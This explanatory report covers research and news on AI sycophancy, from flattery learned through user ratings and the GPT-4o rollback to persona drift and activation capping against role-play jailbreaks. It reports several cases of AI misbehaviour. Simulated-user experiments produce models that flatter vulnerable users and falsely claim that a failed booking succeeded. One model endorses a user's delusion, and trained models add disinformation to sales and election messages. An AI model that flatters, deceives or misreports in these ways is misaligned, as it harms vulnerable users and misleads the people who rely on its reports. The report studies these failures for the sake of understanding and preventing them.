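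Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see what happened to a user afterwards.

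To measure approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The above-average approval appeared for all three risks and was consistent across topics. It fell where users regretted acting on Claude's words, but stayed above average where a conversation showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Users who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, but those who have come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the help. Users can therefore rate bad advice poorly once they see its consequences, and still rate a response highly if they never discover its mistake.

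Developers do not have to train on raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 synthetic conversations that invited disempowering answers, such as a user asking for a moral verdict, and kept the 360 that most often produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The team then used best-of-*N* sampling, in which the preference model chose the best answer from increasingly large sets. If the model had strongly favoured disempowering answers, their share of the chosen answers would have risen as the sets grew.

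The share hardly changed. This preference model did not reward disempowerment as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness. It also did not reliably select against disempowerment, even though less disempowering answers were available. However, the prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. Sharma and colleagues say the true effect could be smaller than the one they measured.

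### Learning which users to flatter

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether sensible users would outvote the ones who reward bad answers, as a developer might hope. They used other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from conversations in four settings.

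Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views. In a third setting, it hid the drawbacks of a harmful act a user was considering. In the fourth, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the tool and gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

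In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy-like setting, the researchers then reduced the share of such users, whom they call "gameable", to 2%, while the other 98% rewarded appropriate advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from cues in their background, such as signs of overdependence on the therapist. It encouraged harmful behaviour with them and behaved well with everyone else.

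Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain why the majority did not win. Training adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. Suppose that gameable users score flattery 0.8 and candour 0.5, and that everyone else gives the reverse scores. If the model could not distinguish the two groups, the average score would be 0.51 for flattery and 0.79 for candour, so training would favour candour for all users. If it can distinguish them, it scores higher by flattering the gameable users and being candid with everyone else. Prompts usually don't identify paid annotators, so a model has less opportunity to learn this targeting from them than from users.

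Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from claiming false successes to a subtler form of deception, trying to talk users out of the trip.

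Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A test written for typical users is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The experiment shows that such targeting can develop, but not how often it happens in commercial products. It involved no real people, and the researchers concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. They also trained on simulated approval until it stopped rising, with no competing score for honesty, which is close to setting *w*U to 1 in the earlier example. Similar problems appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion weights, so they were not limited to one small model.

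### Approval as evidence of quality

Approval also gives developers information that no specification can. Users notice when code fails, when an answer ignores half of their question or when an explanation is too advanced for them. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions generally rose with helpfulness. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, even the harsh chatbot received a respectable quality rating. Its rival scored 0.46 points, or 9%, higher, which implies that participants gave the harsh version a little over 5 out of 7.

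A simple way to reconcile these findings is to treat a rating as perceived quality plus a bonus for flattery, say 0.3. A working program with no compliments scores 0.9, while a broken one with praise for the user's idea scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the better answer wins. With the cover letter, a candid critique might score 0.6 and a compliment 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the compliment wins. Ratings therefore favour the better answer unless the difference in quality is small or hard to see.

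On this account, ratings could become less useful as models improve. Sharma and colleagues suggest that more capable models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would be overrepresented in the feedback. When both answers are competent, users are more likely to prefer the more agreeable one. None of these studies measured this effect directly.

More ratings would not solve the problem, because a larger sample averages out random mistakes but not a preference that judges share. If 60% of judges prefer agreement, a million more comparisons would only measure the resulting gap of 0.41 more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no quantity of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot show whether the chosen one was better or just more agreeable.

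Preference training does not always increase flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that flattery does not increase if judges reliably reward corrections over agreement, including among the highest-scoring answers. They also derive a penalty on agreement that prevents an increase while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. Whether preference data rewards flattery depends on who judges the answers and what they can check.

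A programmer can run a model's code before rating it, but someone who asks whether they were right to leave a sibling off a guest list has no such test and may never hear the sibling's side. The weight on user ratings matters much less for code, since users want code that works and the specification calls for it, than for personal advice, where what users want can conflict with the specification. A single weight for both kinds of request therefore has to compromise between learning from informed users and avoiding flattery of uninformed ones.

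## Usage metrics and customer demand: the case of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Test users, critics, paying subscribers and OpenAI staff wanted different models, and each group got its way at least once before the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

### Training on what users preferred

ChatGPT began in 2022 as a demonstration, and its makers paid little attention to how often people used it. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, hired a company to count users by the hour, day, week and month. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Turley told the newspaper that the decision was controversial, because until then the company had cared whether its demonstrations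 impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

ChatGPT also shows some users two answers and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (*The Wall Street Journal*) that it did this millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the results. Staff called the approach LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). One staff member's description matches an ordinary preference model, trained on choices by users instead of paid annotators.

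Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. When OpenAI made GPT-4o the default in May 2024, it topped the site's leaderboard with record scores. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase one person described to Schechner and colleagues as a "'wow' bump". Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates.

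The account comes from unnamed people and gives no figure for how much weight users' choices received. If it is accurate, public selection shaped GPT-4o from the beginning and mostly favored qualities that OpenAI's capability tests did not measure.

### HH wins the test and loses the public

For the April 2025 update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

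OpenAI then asked Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what it calls a "vibe check". The team said HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and praised users extravagantly. At this stage OpenAI gave more weight to the test users than to its own specialists, and it released HH, completing the rollout on April 25.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, the company lacked a way to recognise the problem, while by the employees' account it had identified the problem but gave more weight to the usage figures. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because of favourable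 test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The most vocal users objected almost at once. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

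Public complaints had therefore reversed a decision based on public preference. An A/B test counts a mild preference as much as a strong one, while complaints come mostly from people who feel strongly. Suppose that 540 of 1,000 testers slightly prefer HH and 460 prefer the older version, including 20 who strongly dislike HH. HH wins the test by 54% to 46%, but if only those 20 people post about it, the online reaction looks almost unanimously hostile. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

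Users may also have judged HH differently once they could see its responses to other people. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to doubt it until they see strangers get the same praise for worse plans. Test users mostly saw only their own conversations. Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor the *Times* mentions a fall in usage after the release, so most users may have liked HH, and a well-founded complaint from a minority may have led to its withdrawal.

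In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later post-mortem, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

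### The version that OpenAI restored

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had already written, in a post quoted by Fortune, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which included GG, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

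Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the most flattering version of GPT-4o and return to a milder one. The *Journal*'s reporting suggests why the rollback did not remove more of the flattery. OpenAI's post-mortem focused on the thumbs ratings added in April, but side-by-side choices had been part of GPT-4o's training since before its launch, so removing the April update could not undo the influence of those choices.

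GG remained the default through the spring and summer. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Several families sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI and others say it is unclear whether the people affected would have become ill without the chatbot, while some doctors say that a chatbot inclined to agree can worsen delusions in vulnerable users.

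An earlier study had given OpenAI a reason to be careful with usage figures. The company and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it does mean that a company that treats daily use as a sign of success may be counting people who are in trouble.

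In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and said less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it would track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

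It is reasonable to measure how often users return instead of how long they stay. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to OpenAI's computing costs without adding revenue, while a customer who finds the product useless will cancel. But people return to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that fixes their spreadsheets, and HH had done well on this measure.

### GPT-5 and the demand for its predecessor

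Three days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model it had trained to be less agreeable. Engineers had collected examples that would normally lead to excessive agreement and taught the model not to respond that way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to provoke them. The company acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction, but said this one came with other improvements.

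Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users wanted GPT-4o back. They found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. One wrote on a Reddit forum hosted by Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote in a post quoted in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. It also adjusted GPT-5, and Asianet Newsable, citing CNBC, reports that Altman told journalists the model's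 tone was now "warmer".

In April, user complaints forced OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering, and in August they forced it to bring back GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. The two groups of users were probably mostly different people. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check contracts notices when it gushes, while someone who talks to it every evening misses the flattery when it stops. Responding to complaints favors whichever group has just lost something, so a company that does this each time can reverse its decisions even if no one has changed their mind.

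### Letting users choose a personality

OpenAI responded by offering users a choice of personalities rather than seeking one that would satisfy everyone. It had argued in April that a single default could not capture the preferences of 500 million people. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, all of which met OpenAI's internal standard for sycophancy. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that the GPT-5.1 update in November added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs".

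Under this arrangement, users choose the model's manner, while OpenAI decides which manners to offer and which values they share. This works to the extent that manner and values can be separated. For example, an applicant who picks Friendly can get feedback on their cover letter that is both kind and accurate. The arrangement does less for someone who likes GPT-4o because it agrees with them, since no approved option is supposed to do that. The default also still matters, because the personalities were opt-in.

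OpenAI also had control through its router, which decides which model answers a message. It trained the router partly on user behaviour, including when people switched models and which answers they preferred. From September 2025, OpenAI also used the router to override some users' choice of model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that it sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models that handled them better. A subscriber who had selected GPT-4o could therefore receive an answer from another model when they most wanted GPT-4o.

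### Two growth alerts

By mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues and could relax some restrictions. The company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't measure what part ChatGPT played in these users' conditions.

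The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange about sycophancy in the spring.

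Engineers could meet a 5% growth target without making a model flattering, for example through faster answers or better search. During the same month, OpenAI also updated GPT-5 to give 65% fewer responses that fell short of its guidance on mental health. But if a team must raise daily use and knows that a warmer personality raises it, the team will adjust personality too. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company wrote that users had made clear that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart, and it described the most-used version as "warmer".

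A more urgent alert followed in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes an internal memo in which Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. According to the *Journal*, which obtained more of the memo, Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave an example of the intended result: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also asked for more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on a user's past conversations and can mirror their tone.

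Altman wanted to make better use of the kind of signals that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. According to the *Journal*, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the rest. The company said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review and safety testing. These statements could both be true, because a developer can learn more from users' choices, such as which answers solved their problem, without giving approval more weight. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did this or gave approval more weight, because they do not know how it weighted the signals.

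OpenAI staff disagreed about how much popularity should count. Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers prioritised more capable reasoning models that did less for everyday chat. A spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted. By the *Journal*'s account, the code red favoured Simo and Friar's side, at least for its planned eight weeks.

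### Competing for votes

Users voted on rival companies' models too. A month before the memo, Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert visitors' choices into scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a model that wins 60% of its contests against a rival ends up about 70 points ahead. Like other ratings, the score does not record why voters preferred a model, so a developer can raise it by improving either the model's reasoning or its politeness.

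When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the same month as HH, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the LM Arena leaderboard. The model tested was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emoji and differed from the version Meta had released for download. LM Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and it changed its own rules in response. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LM Arena tested it.

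The two versions shared a name and an underlying design, so most of the gap probably came from the tuning. Every other developer could see from the episode how much a developer could gain in the rankings by fitting a model to the voters, though it does not show that the experimental version was less truthful.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such competition does to honesty. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained the models on the messages that the audiences preferred. Success and misconduct rose together:

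| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Each competitor could gain a small advantage, and the accompanying dishonesty usually grew by a larger percentage.

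An increase of 188.6% nearly triples the rate of disinformation, but the rate could still be low if it started low. The audiences were also language models that judged each message when they read it, whereas real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, and real voters sometimes find out that a candidate lied. Competition for approval is most likely to reward deception when people learn the truth late or never.

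### Retiring GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. It credited the people who had asked for the model's return with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, better support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

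Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly would be 800,000. The share is low partly because only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August, and even they had to select it over the default. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

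The #keep4o movement, which opposed GPT-4o's retirement, accused OpenAI in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of making the share of people who chose the model look small by counting hundreds of millions who could not select it. The movement said the router had lowered the figure further by diverting conversations to other models. It also objected that subscribers got only 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, a promise TechBriefly (2026) also reports. The campaign wanted OpenAI to restore access, apologise and release the model's weights so that others could run it.

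Supporters argued mainly that GPT-4o was an accessibility aid that helped people, particularly neurodivergent people, organise their thoughts and deal with others. They rejected the view that they were addicted to flattery. They also pointed out that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4o as warm and companionable, and thought it unfair for the company to treat the resulting attachment as a disorder.

The campaign supported this with its own survey of 604 people, which reported that 75% of users had more real-world human connection as a result of GPT-4o and only 1% had worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. The survey cannot show how GPT-4o affected its users in general, because people who benefited from a product are more likely to join a campaign to save it than people it harmed, and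 there was no comparison group. It is better evidence that some users valued the model for reasons other than praise, and that OpenAI's usage figure could not measure those reasons.

OpenAI did not give way this time. It let business customers keep GPT-4o inside customised assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's help pages, then withdrew it from every ChatGPT plan. By the campaign's account, an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" months earlier. Supporters took this as contempt for users, but it also expresses the developer's view that the trait customers loved was a defect.

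A small group with an intense preference for GPT-4o got its way in August 2025 but not in February 2026. By then OpenAI had built alternatives that satisfied enough of the other subscribers, and it had less to lose by refusing. OpenAI retired later models more gradually. In May 2026 it gave subscribers 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, a reasoning model.

### Adjusting the default in 2026

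After GPT-4o, OpenAI kept changing how ChatGPT talks. Its release notes describe the changes made in the first five months of the year, and press reports and a later announcement describe those that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to context |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
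| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer emoji, more use of a person's past chats |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| Late June | GPT-5.5 Instant | More conversational, better at advice |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid plans) | More focused, with corrections where agreement would not help |

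OpenAI said that the March 3 update directly reflected user feedback. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the May 5 model came with a control showing which memories shaped an answer. Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026) covers the June change.

OpenAI made the default model more conversational in January and more measured less than three weeks later. If user approval alone had steered the default, it would probably have become steadily warmer. The teasers removed in March resemble clickbait headlines, although OpenAI did not say where the model had learned them. Most of the changes concern manner, where the company loses little by following its users. The August update came closer to values. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presented a model that corrects people as an improvement for customers, when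 a billion people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which also describes Anthropic gaining ground among programmers and businesses. CTech's *Code red* reports that OpenAI planned to shift its focus towards those customers. That shift could ease the conflict over flattery, which is milder for code than for personal advice, but not within ChatGPT, where people still ask for help with both.

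User complaints also continue to make OpenAI reverse smaller decisions. In December 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked it to. Keverenge (2026) explains in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that OpenAI had told an earlier model to use names less often. The company admitted that it had overcorrected and began to reverse the change.

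## How a model's persona drifts within a conversation

OpenAI's updates changed ChatGPT for everyone. A single user can also change how a model behaves through what they type, but the change lasts only for that conversation and doesn't alter the model's weights.

### How text moves a model with fixed weights

A model processes every token of a conversation, the user's and its own, with the same weights. It stores intermediate results for each token and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on them when it predicts the next one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calculates that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous 100. A long chat can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and any of them can influence the next word.

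A model with weights θ gives answer *y* to message *x* after conversation *c* with probability *p*θ(*y* | *x*, *c*). Persona drift comes from changes in *c*, whereas training changes θ. To tell them apart, one can ask the same question in a new conversation with memory switched off. If the model gives its original answer again, the context caused the change.

Context can change a model's stated values as well as its tone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety queries before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. GPT-5's changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model instead tried to persuade it by supplying information. Stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while the actions the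 models chose kept changing in later ones. The team picked safety queries on which the two models initially disagreed, so the rates may be lower for less contested questions.

### Finding the assistant among 275 characters

To see what happens inside a model when its persona changes, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, first mapped the personas a model can adopt. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

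1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each that told the model to play it.
2. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.
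4. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that played it. Activations are the thousands of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. The average is the role vector.

They also recorded 1,200 answers in which the model behaved normally, to represent the default assistant.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from that end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

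This suggested that the main difference between personas is how much they resemble the assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

*v* = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

They used only the vectors from answers in which the model fully played a role. The result points in much the same direction as the first component. They recommend this method for other models because the first component might capture something else in them.

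The axis is a straight line from the average character to the default assistant. Projecting an answer onto the axis means finding the point on that line nearest to the answer's activations and ignoring every other difference. A higher value means that the model's activity is more like its activity when it acts as an ordinary assistant, and less like its activity when it plays someone else. The projection does not measure honesty or kindness. The angel and demon roles lay at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

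The axis also affects behaviour. The researchers could make a model more or less willing to take on a role by steering it, which means adding a multiple of *v* to its activations. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer "with over a decade of experience". Steering towards the assistant made all three models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that work through role-play.

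Much of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed the phrase "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to build the assistant from helpful people in the pre-training text, and a conversation can still bring out many other characters.

### What moves the persona and what keeps it in place

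Lu and colleagues next had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the three open models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further from the assistant persona. This happened with every model and every simulated user, without any deliberate jailbreak.

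The kind of message mattered as well as the subject. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models in place. Four kinds of message moved them away:

- disclosures of emotional vulnerability;
- pressure to reflect on their own workings, often with a complaint that they were hedging;
- demands to describe what their experience feels like;
- requests to write in a particular author's voice.

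Most of the movement followed the user's latest message rather than building up slowly over the conversation. The meaning of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. A model therefore moves a long way mainly because the user keeps sending the kind of messages that move it. The user is also responding to the model, so the two can escalate together.

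A change of subject can reverse the drift. In one test, Qwen received a jailbreak prompt to act as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's projection returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

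A model is more likely to give harmful answers when it is further from its assistant persona, but it doesn't always give them. The researchers combined 2,750 opening exchanges, in each of which the model played some role, with 440 harmful follow-up requests. The model's distance from the assistant persona after the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers, which means distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Harmful answers were very rare when the model stayed close to the assistant persona.

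One simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept rejecting its caution and later mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen eventually replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In effect, the user had selected a persona without any ratings or training, by rejecting cautious answers until Qwen gave a different kind.

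Drift can also move a model back towards the developer's default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models lost an assigned role within eight rounds of conversation, or gradually stopped following a user's instructions and returned to their usual behaviour. One proposed cause is that the model pays less attention to the opening instructions as the conversation grows. A custom persona that a business gives a model may therefore fade even if no user objects to it.

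### Coding sessions that last for hours

The open models that Lu and colleagues studied are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested newer models by looking only at what they wrote. They collected 57 real coding sessions from volunteers, copied each conversation at several points, and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

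A judge model then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept the usual assistant manner. The team tested 23 models with one long session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after the filler. A model that normally said it had no preferences might choose Python after the session. The change appeared at the earliest checkpoints and did not grow steadily after that. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary.

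This result may be compatible with the finding that coding keeps a model in its assistant persona, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models were helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question, which is closer to the kind of message that causes drift. In their test, a model could stay in its assistant persona during the work and still be easier to move out of it afterwards.

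The size of the effect is uncertain. Five judge models' scores for the answers from the full set of sessions differed even on the effect's average direction, and the combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. Simple counts of hedging and expressive phrases did show a shift. Newer models also varied widely in a September 2026 extension, where Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 fell in between. A stated fondness for Python is harmless, so these results are more informative about manner than values.

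Ding and colleagues reversed most of the change by adding a reminder of about 78 tokens that the model was an AI assistant, along with an example of the expected format. This is consistent with a change in context, since undoing a change in the weights usually takes more training.

### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift from inside the model. Constant steering towards the assistant can damage a model's other abilities, so activation capping intervenes only when the projection falls too low. At each chosen layer, it updates the activations *h* by the rule

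*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and τ is the lowest value allowed. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. Suppose that τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3*v* and raises the projection to 10. It leaves the activations in every other direction alone.

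To choose τ, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and many more from other roles, and tried four thresholds. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability, and is close to the default assistant's average. The researchers found that they needed to cap several layers at once, so they applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

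Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary of the research gives a figure of roughly 50%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the same user messages, the capped Qwen no longer endorsed the user's theory.

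A 60% reduction still leaves many failures. If a set of jailbreaks succeeds 80% of the time, capping would bring the rate down to 32%. The researchers also used these jailbreaks to choose the cap's settings, so capping might work less well against new ones. None of their four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, where users have good reasons to want a different voice and a cap is most likely to interfere.

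Another limit is that the axis varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it again from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Their English axis closely matched the published one, at 0.964. The axes for the other languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

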